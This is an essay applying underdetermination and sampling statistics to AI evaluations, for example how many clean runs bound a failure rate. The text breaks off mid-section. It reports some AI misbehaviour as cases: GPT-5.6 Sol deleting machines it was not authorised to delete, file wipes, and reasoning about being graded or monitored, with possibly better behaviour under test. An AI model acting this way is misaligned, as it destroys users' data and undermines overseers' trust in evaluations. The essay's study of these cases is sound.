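# Can More Testing Settle Claims About AI Behaviour? Finite Data, Noisy Data and Total Evidence

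## Claims about model behaviour and what it would take to settle them

An AI evaluation gives an AI model a set of tasks under stated conditions and scores what the model does. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, governments and outside researchers run their own tests, and much of the public evidence that a model is safe, capable or honest comes from this work. Every evaluation has a limited number of tests, its scoring can be wrong, and its conditions only resemble those of deployment, the model's real use. When a result leaves a claim in doubt, people usually propose more testing. Whether that would help depends on what the claim is and why the evidence doesn't settle it. Philosophers of science have long argued over general versions of this problem, including whether evidence can single out one theory among its rivals, whether people who start with different opinions must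 come to agree as evidence accumulates, and what it would mean to take all the evidence into account.

### From runs to a score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the parts of an evaluation. A test item has defined inputs and criteria for success. Each attempt at an item is a run (Anthropic's word is "trial"), and testers make several runs per item because a model can pass an item once and fail it the next time. A grader then decides whether each run succeeded or failed. The grader may be a program that checks for a definite result, a second AI model that applies a written rubric, or a person. A benchmark is a fixed, reusable set of items with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the share of runs with a given outcome. When testers are studying an unwanted behaviour, they measure the failure rate, which is the share of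 runs, under stated conditions, in which the model shows that behaviour.

Even at this stage, someone has had to decide what to count. Many evaluations now test agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a file system and take a series of actions to complete a task. An agent that books flights may announce that a flight is booked, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the announcement will pass some runs that failed. A grader can also fail a run that arguably succeeded. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item on which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but in the company's view it served the customer better than the expected answer would have.

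A claim based on a benchmark score needs a justification beyond the score itself. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that an agent that scores 82% on a benchmark does not necessarily have 82% of the ability that the benchmark's name suggests. The paper examined five widely used agent set-ups and found that nobody had assessed the grading step for any of them in a form that the paper's model could quantify. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a score, never to a benchmark on its own. A developer's test on questions about supplied text and a firm's own study of memos that its staff have reviewed may both be sound without either confirming the other.

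### Five kinds of claim

Different claims about a model's behaviour require different evidence. Someone may claim that a model did something at least once, that it fails at a given rate under stated conditions, that it is better than another model, that it never or almost never does something, or that it has a hidden property such as a capability or an aim.

One well-documented case is enough to prove an existence claim. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes such a case. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, to delete three named virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it substituted three others without asking, killed the processes running there and forcibly removed working copies of code. However many other tests the model passes, they cannot disprove that this happened. In *How Open Must Language Models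 be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept existence proofs even from closed models, whose inner workings are private, although they think most broader inferences from such models are currently unreliable.

Existence claims are easy to establish partly because they leave frequency open. In July 2026 users complained that GPT-5.6 had wiped their files, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported OpenAI's account that this had happened in "a handful" of cases and was extremely rare. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, said it usually happened when the user had switched on full access without a sandbox (a sealed-off environment that limits what the agent can touch) and the model, trying to set up a temporary directory, deleted the user's home directory by mistake.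 A handful of reports, without the total number of uses, establishes that the deletions occur but not how often, and the true rate could be ten times higher or lower without changing that conclusion.

A rate claim gives the frequency of a behaviour under particular conditions, which are easily left out of a headline. OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would be graded "violating" under its harassment policy. It had the model write a new final turn for past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and labelled the results automatically. The same model can look far worse under other conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites in OpenAI's destructive-actions test, which deliberately plants conflicting user edits in the agent's workspace. Because the conflicts are planted, the score doesn't imply that one in six ordinary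 working sessions would end in lost data.

The conditions also include the model's version. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, which was run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the same model.

Comparisons can be easier to settle than the rates they compare, since an error that affects both models equally cancels out. OpenAI gives this as its reason for comparing one simulation with another instead of with live traffic. Its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, produced roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including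 ones that cause data loss. Since "half as many" could describe high or low absolute numbers, it helps a buyer choose the safer model more than it helps them judge whether either is safe enough.

However, errors do not always affect both models equally. GPT-5.6 Sol described its planned deletions more openly in its written reasoning than GPT-5.5 had, which made its destructive behaviour easier for a monitoring model to catch. OpenAI warns that the change does not necessarily mean more destruction. A claim that one model is better must also specify the measure. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on avoiding overwrites and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83, but both scored 0.44 when the measure also required a correct solution to the task.

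A claim that a model never does something covers every possible use of the model, so no finite series of tests can prove it, though a single counterexample would refute it. A claim that the model "almost never" does something is easier to settle once someone specifies how rarely, because it becomes a claim about a very low rate. OpenAI's monitor sorts misbehaviour in coding work into severity levels from 0 to 4, where level 4 means that the act is part of a broader misaligned plan. The company reports only that it has "not observed" GPT-5.6 Sol at level 4, which has been triggered only by synthetic tests of the monitor. To conclude from this that such behaviour does not happen, a reader has to judge how much traffic the monitor covered and how reliably it would detect such a plan.

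Claims about hidden properties require the most support. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, separates a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, which they cannot. Arithmetic accuracy is a criterion, and a high score supports the claim that people can use the model as a calculator, but it gives very little support to the claim that the model is intelligent. The term "construct" comes from psychological testing, where it means an unobservable trait that a test is supposed to measure. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) traces the idea of construct validity to Cronbach and Meehl and criticises benchmark designers for often leaving their constructs implicit. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues, the more abstract an inference is, the stronger the conditions it has to meet, and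 contrary evidence about any added condition can undermine it.

### Settled for what purpose

A claim is settled for a stated purpose when the evidence for it is strong enough that no feasible further test is likely to reverse the verdict. The definition has to include the purpose because which errors are acceptable depends on the decision.

Test results can be enough to justify precautions without settling what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that this coding model passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI regards such results as necessary but not sufficient for the "High" level of capability, partly because the simulated networks lacked the active defences of a hardened target. It could not be certain that the model had High capability, but it applied the High-level safeguards because it could no longer rule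 that capability out. Further tests might still have shown that the model fell short of that level.

In the second case, suppose testers have established beyond reasonable doubt that an agent solves a certain kind of task in 75% of runs. If the runs are independent, a programmer who can ask for three attempts and keep any one that works will get a working solution about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). A company that puts the agent in front of customers needs it to work every time, and the chance of three successes in a row is about 42% (0.75³). Anthropic uses this calculation to explain why the two users need different metrics. The agent is reliable enough for the programmer but not for the company, even though its success rate is the same for both.

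A developer can abuse a definition like this by choosing an undemanding purpose and declaring the claim settled. The only protection is to state the purpose with the claim, so that others can object to the purpose.

### Credence, likelihood and intervals

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that an agent is careful thinks the agent is as likely to be careful as not. A prior credence, or prior, is the credence a person has before seeing the evidence in question.

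Suppose an agent is either careful and wrongly deletes files in 1% of runs, or careless and does so in 10%. The probability of ten independent clean runs is 0.99¹⁰, about 0.90, if the agent is careful, and 0.90¹⁰, about 0.35, if it is careless. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one claim than under the other, here 0.90/0.35, or about 2.6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone who starts at even odds that the agent is careful ends at 2.6 to 1, a credence of 0.72. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.1 ends at only 0.22.

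A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. If 20 of 100 independent runs fail, the interval is about 13% to 29%.

### A thousand clean runs

Suppose a tester gives an AI agent access to a user's files and runs it 10 times on each of 100 scenarios. Some scenarios include instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch", which OpenAI lists among the simple requests that can hide destructive commands. The grader flags no unauthorised deletion in any of the 1,000 runs.

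The result shows that the agent can get through these scenarios without being flagged. It includes no wrongful deletions, but it is only weak evidence that the agent never makes them. If logs later showed that the agent had deleted a user's files without permission, that one case would settle the claim that such deletions happen, whatever the test results were.

Even under ideal assumptions, a measured failure rate of zero in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000. How informative the result is depends on which rates are being compared. A run of 1,000 successes is about 21,000 times more probable if the model wrongly deletes something once in 10,000 runs than if it does so once in 100, which is enough evidence to outweigh almost any prior. But if the choice is between one in 10,000 and one in a million, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1, so the result should barely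 change anyone's opinion. Both ratios assume that the runs are independent, and ten attempts at the same scenario may well not be.

The test can't show that the agent is better than another until the other has taken it too. Suppose an older agent did, and the grader flagged five deletions in its 1,000 runs. OpenAI makes its comparisons with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two agents were equally reliable, in this case about 6%. OpenAI treats anything under 10% as a measured change, without correcting for the number of comparisons it makes, so by that standard the new agent is better. The result does not meet the 5% threshold common in many sciences.

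Testing can't establish that the agent "never" wrongly deletes files, and whether it can establish "almost never" depends on what rate that means. If the agent wrongly deleted files as rarely as OpenAI expects GPT-5.6 Sol to break the harassment policy, 8.6 times in 100,000, a test of this size would still find no wrongful deletions about 92% of the time. That rate might not bother an operator with a dozen users, but one with millions of daily sessions would face hundreds of wrongful deletions a day.

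The clean runs fit the claim that the agent has a hidden property, respect for the user's authority over the files. They also fit the claim that it has only a narrow trained habit, and such rival explanations are a persistent problem for inferences about hidden properties. The habit is a realistic possibility because OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. An agent with that training might do well in every scenario that resembles it and still have no general regard for permission.

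The clean result could mislead for several different reasons. The tester may have run too few tests to catch a rare failure. The measurement may be faulty. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails an item on every one of many runs, the most likely cause is a broken item, and a grader that never flags anything may be broken too. The interpretation of the result may rest on doubtful assumptions, such as that the simulated file system works like a real one or that the company will release the version it tested. Users may put the agent in situations that none of the 100 scenarios covers, such as full access without a sandbox. And the agent may behave differently when tested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded or monitored, and did so considerably more often in some purpose-built evaluations than in simulations of ordinary use. OpenAI cautions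 that good behaviour under such conditions may not reflect the model's real dispositions.

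## Underdetermination: when the same evidence fits rival claims

A thousand clean runs fit an agent that respects the user's authority over the files and an agent with a narrow trained habit equally well. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not decide between rival claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. This rules out six oranges but doesn't settle whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The encyclopedia calls this problem "contrastive", as distinct from the "holist" problem that the French physicist Pierre Duhem raised, in which a failed prediction does not show which of several assumptions is wrong. The contrastive problem arises even when every prediction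 succeeds.

### The argument from finite data

The argument starts from the premise that any finite set of results fits many hypotheses. Suppose measurements at x = 0, 1 and 2 give the values 0, 1 and 2. The line y = x passes through all three points. So does the curve y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c, because the added term is zero at each measured point.

The next premise is that these hypotheses give different predictions for untested cases. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 3 + 6c, which can be any number depending on c. If someone measures 3 there, every curve in the family is ruled out except the line. But multiplying the added term by (x − 3) produces a new family that fits all four points. The same step can be repeated after every new measurement, so infinitely many curves always remain, even though each measurement rules out infinitely many.

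The last premise is that a result favours one hypothesis over another only if the result has different probabilities under the two. When both fit equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior odds stay the same. Someone who thought the line a thousand times more probable than a particular curve before the measurements will still think so afterwards. So the data alone are never enough to select one hypothesis. People who settle on the line rely partly on something else, such as a preference for simplicity or knowledge of how the quantity behaves elsewhere.

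Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, applies the argument to machine learning. For any prediction, infinitely many models fit all the past data and also give that prediction. With a flexible neural network, for example, a researcher can add the desired prediction to the data as if it were an observation. For some types of network, a theorem guarantees that some settings reproduce the enlarged dataset as closely as the researcher likes.

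The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that the same problem arises outside curve-fitting. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds dug up in 2031. The date in its definition doesn't show that "grue" is artificial, because speakers of a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green".

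The same construction applies to the file-handling agent. An agent is "date-careful" if it leaves files alone in every run before 2030 and wrongly deletes them from then on. All 1,000 clean runs fit the hypothesis that the agent is date-careful.

Hardly anyone would worry about a date-careful agent, and *Demystifying Underdetermination*, by Larry Laudan, gives grounds for that attitude. Laudan says that arguments from such rivals treat whatever is logically possible as if it were reasonable. Deductive logic can't choose between "careful" and "date-careful", but logic together with the ordinary principles of scientific reasoning might. Laudan also separates the modest claim that some rival fits the evidence from the drastic claim that every rival can be made to fit it equally well. He thinks people argue for the modest claim and then draw conclusions from the drastic one. Worrall (2009), in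 *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, agrees that anyone can construct a rival that fits the existing data, but sees no reason to regard it as equally well supported. The date-careful hypothesis fits because it copies the ordinary hypothesis's predictions up to the present, so it has never predicted anything that the ordinary one had not already predicted.

The standard reply draws on W. V. O. Quine, who held that all our beliefs form a single web and that any of them can be revised. If so, the principles of good reasoning belong to the web too, and Laudan cannot simply assume them when he argues against Quine. This is a serious point about the foundations of knowledge, but it matters less for testing AI, where both sides normally accept the same principles. A more important limit is that Laudan's argument removes only unreasonable rivals. The narrow habit is a reasonable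 rival, because OpenAI's training on conflicting edits could produce it, and no principle of good reasoning lets a tester dismiss it.

### Transient, exact and approximate

More tests can help decide between rival claims only if the claims predict different results. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar called underdetermination by the evidence people currently have "transient". In such cases the rivals' predictions do differ, but nobody has yet obtained the results that would separate them.

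Cosmologists were in this position in the 1950s. Some thought that the universe had begun in a hot, dense state (the Big Bang), and others that it had always looked much as it does now (the Steady State). In *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*, Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025) describe how observations ended the dispute in the 1960s. Counts of radio sources at different distances agreed with the Big Bang theory. Astronomers found relic radiation at about 3 degrees above absolute zero, close to what theorists had predicted a decade earlier, and they measured far more helium than they would expect if stars had made most of it. Defenders of the Steady State theory tried to repair it, but most astronomers soon gave it up.

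The careful and careless agents from the earlier example are transient rivals too. Ten clean runs favoured the careful one only slightly, but a hundred would favour it by nearly 14,000 to 1.

With exact underdetermination, the rival claims predict the same observations in every possible case. The best-known example, from Bas van Fraassen, is that Newton's physics gives the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. There is one version of the theory for each velocity, and nobody inside the universe could ever find evidence that favours one version over another.

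Philosophers disagree about whether such versions are rivals. John Norton argues that if we can prove two theories are observationally equivalent, we can't rule out that they are one theory in different words (reported in Wolf and Read, 2025, *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*). Magnus and Greg Frost-Arnold (2010) call this the "identical rivals" response. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, responds differently to van Fraassen's example. He argues that the theory doesn't need a claim about the universe's velocity and itself implies that nobody could have evidence for one, so a sensible Newtonian would leave it out and lose nothing.

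In some disputes about AI models, one person claims that an agent respects its user's authority, and another claims that it has no such respect but acts, in every possible situation, exactly as if it did. No test of behaviour could favour either claim. An operator who only wants the files to be safe can drop the question, as Stanford drops the velocity. Anyone who thinks the question matters in itself needs another kind of evidence, such as evidence about the model's internal workings.

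*Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (Pitts, 2011) describes an intermediate case that philosophers had largely overlooked until then. In James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the photon, the particle of light, has no mass. In a family of alternative theories named after Alexandru Proca, the photon does have mass. There is one such theory for each possible mass, and the smaller the mass, the closer the theory's predictions are to Maxwell's.

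T₀ is Maxwell's massless theory, and Tₘ is the theory with mass m, where m can be any positive number. Pitts says that the family of theories Tₘ approximates T₀ arbitrarily closely if the predictions of Tₘ tend to those of T₀ as m tends to zero. The predictions of any single Tₘ differ from those of T₀ by a definite amount, so a precise enough experiment could tell the two apart. But every experiment has finite precision, so if T₀ fits the data, all the theories with a small enough mass fit them too. Better experiments lower the upper limit on the mass but never bring it down to zero. When Pitts wrote, the limit was below 10⁻⁵⁰ grams. Only detecting a mass could settle the matter, by showing that Maxwell's theory is false.

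These rivals make different predictions, so they are distinct theories rather than one theory in different words. The difference matters because, in the usual formulations, only the massless theory has gauge freedom, which means that many mathematical descriptions correspond to the same physical situation. Philosophers have drawn large conclusions from that. There is also reason to be cautious about assuming that a mass is exactly zero, since physicists long assumed this of the neutrino and now believe that it has mass.

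Pitts doesn't claim that every theory has such a family of near-copies. In the quantum versions of the theories that describe the nuclear forces, adding a mass of the ordinary kind changes some predictions by a fixed amount, however small the mass is. So an experiment could in principle distinguish the massless theory from all of those rivals at once. We therefore need to check that the predictions converge before calling a case approximate underdetermination.

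"Permanent" underdetermination has conflicting meanings in this literature, which can mislead readers. Pitts calls his approximate kind of underdetermination "permanent", and Wolf and Read follow him, using "strong" for the exact kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "permanently underdetermined" for the exact kind, in which all possible evidence fails to decide between rival claims.

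Wolf and Read think that much of modern cosmology is in the predicament Pitts describes. Cosmologists summarise the behaviour of dark energy, the name for whatever is making the universe's expansion speed up, with two numbers, the present ratio of its pressure to its energy density and how that ratio changes over time. Models with quite different underlying physics can have arbitrarily close values for both. Two of the models Wolf and Read discuss are practically indistinguishable over the period that astronomers can observe, but in the distant future the universe abruptly collapses in one, while in the other its expansion only stops accelerating. Two hypotheses can therefore agree arbitrarily closely over the range that anyone can check and still disagree completely outside it.

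Their other case is inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe. Here too the main evidence reduces to two numbers. Several models can make one of them, the relative strength of primordial gravitational waves, many orders of magnitude smaller than the next generation of instruments could detect. Wolf and Read acknowledge that these cases differ from the photon's, since they involve many closely spaced models and no counterpart to the massless theory.

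Wolf and Read consider three responses when rival models fit the same evidence. Cosmologists could prefer one model for reasons other than fit, such as its coherence with established physics. They could adopt only what the models have in common. Or they could build an overarching theory that contains all the models as special cases. The second response works fairly well for the simplest dark-energy models, because nearly all of them reduce to the same simple formula over the short stretch of history that matters. Wolf and Read think cosmologists lose little by working with that formula, though they concede that it doesn't show which model is true. They are less impressed by the overarching theory of inflation, which is little more than all the models combined with some parameters left open.

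### "Never" and "rarely"

Pitts writes only about physics, but his definition also fits a common claim about AI models, that "the model never does X under these conditions". Its rivals are the claims that "it does X in a share p of runs", one for each positive p. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing n runs without X is 1 under the "never" claim and (1 − p)ⁿ under a rival. As p tends to zero, (1 − p)ⁿ tends to 1, so the predictions converge, as the definition requires.

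A thousand clean runs all but exclude a failure rate of one in 100 but are very weak evidence against a rate of one in a million. A million clean runs effectively exclude a rate of one in 10,000, but a system that fails once in 100 million runs would still pass that test about 99% of the time. In general, a system with a failure rate of one in 100N has about a 99% chance of completing N runs without a failure, so no finite number of clean runs can exclude every possible failure rate.

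Pitts tries to get further than exclusion by assigning probabilities to the photon's possible masses. He gives zero its own lump of prior probability, because it is a special value, and spreads the rest over the positive masses. Each improvement in the experiments rules out more of the larger masses and scales up the probability of everything that remains, including zero. As long as the prior doesn't favour tiny masses too heavily, the credence in zero approaches 1 as the experimental upper limit on the mass approaches zero. Pitts doubts that this helps much in practice, because the limit may stop falling. Some physicists estimate that, given the age of the universe, no measurement could get below roughly 10⁻⁶⁶ grams. Pitts finds it unclear whether today's credence in a nonzero mass should be nearer 0.55 or one in 100,000, though he notes that few people would choose 0.55.

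The same exercise for the file-handling agent shows how much the result depends on the prior. Suppose two evaluators both start with a credence of 0.5 that the agent never wrongly deletes a file. One spreads the other half of her credence evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. After 1,000 clean runs, her credence in "never" is 0.999. The other spreads his evenly over powers of ten, from one in a billion upwards, so he considers a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 as likely as a rate between 10% and 100%. After the same 1,000 runs, his credence in "never" is 0.61, and after a million clean runs it is still only 0.77. Neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They disagree about how likely very small rates are, and the runs provide the least evidence about those rates. According to some theorems, such differences fade in the long run, but a million runs are not enough here.

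The second evaluator's prior seems more sensible to me for a commercial agent. The first implies that, if the agent ever fails, its failure rate is as likely to be above 50% as below, and nobody believes that about a product a company is about to sell.

It is also doubtful that "never" deserves a lump of probability at all. For the photon's mass, there is a theoretical reason to single out zero, since gauge invariance keeps a massless photon at exactly zero mass. A language model normally picks each fragment of text at random from a list of probabilities, and the standard formula for those probabilities never gives a fragment exactly zero. Some systems cut off the least likely fragments, but in general nothing about the model itself makes a rate of exactly zero likely. An operator can supply a reason to expect zero by denying the agent permission to delete files. The claim that the agent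 never deletes them then depends on whether the permission system works, and very little on the number of clean runs.

Restating the claim with a threshold changes the problem more than any prior does. Suppose the claim is that the agent wrongly deletes files in fewer than one in 1,000 runs, under stated conditions. The claim is then true whether the agent never does this or does it at some tiny rate below the threshold, so nobody has to choose between those hypotheses. If the claim is false, the rate is at least one in 1,000, and the probability of 10,000 clean runs is at most 5 in 100,000. One test of a feasible size can therefore exclude all the rivals together, which no test could do for "never". Wolf and Read's common core approach is much the same, in that it keeps what the indistinguishable hypotheses share and leaves the rest open.

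Some difficulty remains at the threshold. An agent that fails 0.99 times in 1,000 satisfies the claim and one that fails 1.01 times does not, but telling them apart reliably would take tens of millions of runs. This rarely matters, since anyone who can accept one rate can accept the other. The choice of threshold matters much more. An operator with millions of daily sessions would need a far lower one, and testing it might take more clean runs than anyone can carry out. The threshold therefore solves the problem when some failures are tolerable, but helps little when even one in a billion would be too many. In either case, meeting it doesn't show why the agent behaves as it does, so respect and habit both remain possible explanations.

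### Better instruments and missing rivals

In 1991, Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued that what scientists can observe changes as their instruments improve, and that the background assumptions they need to derive predictions change too (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their case). A judgement that two theories are equivalent therefore holds only for a given state of science, which is a good reason not to give up too early on an apparently exact tie. Two explanations of an agent's behaviour that no behavioural test can separate might predict different patterns of activity inside the network, and researchers who learned to read those patterns could then decide between them.

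Critics reply that a theory is still underdetermined if it faces some equivalent rival at any given time, even if the rival changes. The claim that an AI system never behaves in a certain way is a clear example, because whatever small rate a tester rules out, a smaller one still fits the evidence, even with better instruments.

Laudan and Leplin also argue that evidence can support one theory better than another even when both have the same observable consequences. One of them may follow from a more general theory that has its own evidence. Suppose researchers found, across many agents, that training on one sort of conflict nearly always produced restraint in quite different tasks. That would support the hypothesis that this agent has general respect, without running it again. The opposite finding would support the narrow habit. Studying how training generalises might therefore do more to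 decide between the two hypotheses than another thousand runs in the same folders.

John Earman thought that Laudan and Leplin had made their task too easy. The seriousness of underdetermination depends on the method of inference, and they had not specified theirs. Earman used a Bayesian method, in which evidence changes credences as described above. He showed that there is more reason to worry about hypotheses whose vocabulary goes beyond that of the evidence. Underdetermination is a more serious problem for inferences about unobservable things than for inferences about observable things that nobody has observed yet. For AI models, this makes claims about hidden aims more vulnerable than claims about failure rates. A tester could directly observe what an agent would do in an untried folder.

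Earman offered two examples from physics of theories with serious equivalents, and suggested that "only a lack of imagination" might be hiding many more. Most philosophers of science were not persuaded. The convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics, and Philip Kitcher spoke for many when he asked the sceptics to produce a rival explanation first, so that people could judge whether it was serious enough to worry about. André Kukla tried to meet such demands wholesale, with recipes that turn any theory into a rival of itself, for example by supposing that the world obeys the theory only when someone is looking. Stanford objects that this is just Descartes's deceiving demon again, and no special problem for science. (A model that behaves well only when someone is testing it is a less fanciful idea.)

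Kitcher's demand seems fair to me, and people who evaluate AI can often meet it. The narrow habit is a specific rival with a known cause and its own predictions. An agent that has only learned to leave conflicting edits alone might still overwrite a colleague's calendar or cancel someone else's booking. When a rival is this specific, the underdetermination is transient and a tester knows what to try next.

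But the demand also assumes that somebody has already thought of the serious rivals. Stanford argues that, historically, often nobody had. Physicists moved from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then to Newton's and on to the modern theory, and at each stage the evidence they already had also strongly supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived. Stanford calls this underdetermination recurrent, because each case was transient but another always followed. He infers that our best present theories probably also have equally well-supported rivals that we have failed to imagine. He admits that history provides only fallible evidence for this, and several critics doubt that the pattern will continue.

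His examples are fundamental theories of nature, and it's unclear how far they carry over to something as modest as an AI evaluation. A failure rate under fixed conditions should be fairly reliable even if nobody has thought of the mechanism behind the failures. If the tested runs are a random sample of the ones that matter and the grader is right, counting the failures measures how common they are. But an explanation of the agent's good behaviour could be wrong because of a mechanism nobody has thought of. People have been trying to explain how these systems behave for only a few years, and the explanation that is eventually accepted may be one that no current test was designed to look for.

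## Sampling error: what a given number of tests can show

Even with a random sample of runs and a reliable grader, the measured failure rate will usually differ from the true one because the tester tried only some of the cases. This gap, called sampling error, shrinks at a known rate as testers add independent runs, so a tester can work out in advance how many runs a claim requires. A few thousand are enough for many purposes, but a claim about very rare failures can take millions, and much of the research on the subject is about how to manage with fewer.

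### No failures in n tests

If runs fail independently with probability p, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small.

This gives the earlier figure of 0.3% for 1,000 clean runs. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. For a product with 10 million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures daily, and a rate of one in a million would still mean ten. Ten failures a day might matter little if each were a rude reply, but they would be serious if each wiped a hard disk.

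The limit means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a clean series of this length would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.3%, because a probability for the rate itself requires a prior. A prior spread evenly over all rates gives almost exactly the same limit, but others may not.

A single failure in 1,000 runs raises the limit only moderately, from 3 in 1,000 to about 4.7, and a second raises it to about 6.3. Requiring a perfect record can therefore be wasteful. To show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent that fails once in 2,000 runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of achieving this. A test of about 10,500 runs that allows up to five failures supports the same claim, and the same agent would have a 57% chance of passing it.

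### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The 3/n rule assumes that runs are independent, but the 1,000 clean runs in the file-handling example came from 100 scenarios with ten runs each. Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, because whatever makes the scenario easy or hard is present every time. If m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario, the variance of the measured failure rate is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent runs. So n runs give only as much information about the failure rate as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent runs, a number called the effective sample size.

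With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent runs. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%. If all ten runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, r would be 1, the 1,000 runs would be equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the limit would be about 3%.

Running the same scenarios more often hardly helps. At r = 0.5, a hundred runs of each scenario instead of ten would raise the effective sample size from 182 to 198, and no number of repeats could take it past 200. A tester who can afford 1,000 runs, and who wants to know about scenarios of this general kind, learns more from 1,000 scenarios tried once each. (If she cares only about these particular 100, the correlation does no harm.)

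A clean series also gives no information about r, because every run had the same outcome. The tester must take a value from tests in which some runs failed, or assume the worst case. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study a related problem in which a program that has just failed may be more or less likely to fail the next time. In their method, the assessor states in advance how confident she is that the dependence runs in either direction.

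Repeated sampling is useful for measuring how reliably a model handles a particular prompt. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave about 225 prompts from the AIR-BENCH 2024 safety benchmark to OpenAI's GPT-4o and three smaller open models. The first round used three samples per prompt at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. In 81.7% of prompt–model pairs, none of the three samples failed. Broadwater then drew 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in how often they failed. For most prompts, the estimates settled only after 20 to 50 samples. Broadwater doesn't report how many of the pairs with no failures in the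 first round failed later.

This is unsurprising, because three clean samples from a single prompt only put an upper limit of 63% on its failure rate. If a prompt draws an unsafe answer 5% of the time, three samples will all be safe 86% of the time, but 100 samples will all be safe less than 1% of the time.

Sampling each prompt more times turns up at least one failure on more prompts. It shouldn't increase the average failure rate across all the samples, because even one sample per prompt gives the right average in expectation. Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk is therefore only partly right. A buyer who wants the overall rate can use many prompts and few repeats, but someone who needs to know which prompts are dangerous has to repeat them.

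A large benchmark can also contain very little evidence about a particular question. METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only five of them are that long. If a model solved three of five such tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. More attempts at the same five tasks would soon stop helping, for the same reason that more runs of the same 100 scenarios do. METR needs more long tasks, and each one is expensive to build and to time against a person. METR regards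 measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present suite.

### Telling two models apart

A comparison between two models with similar scores also takes more items than most people would guess. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 90% and the other's is 91%, and each answers its own random set of items. The usual formula for the number of items per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

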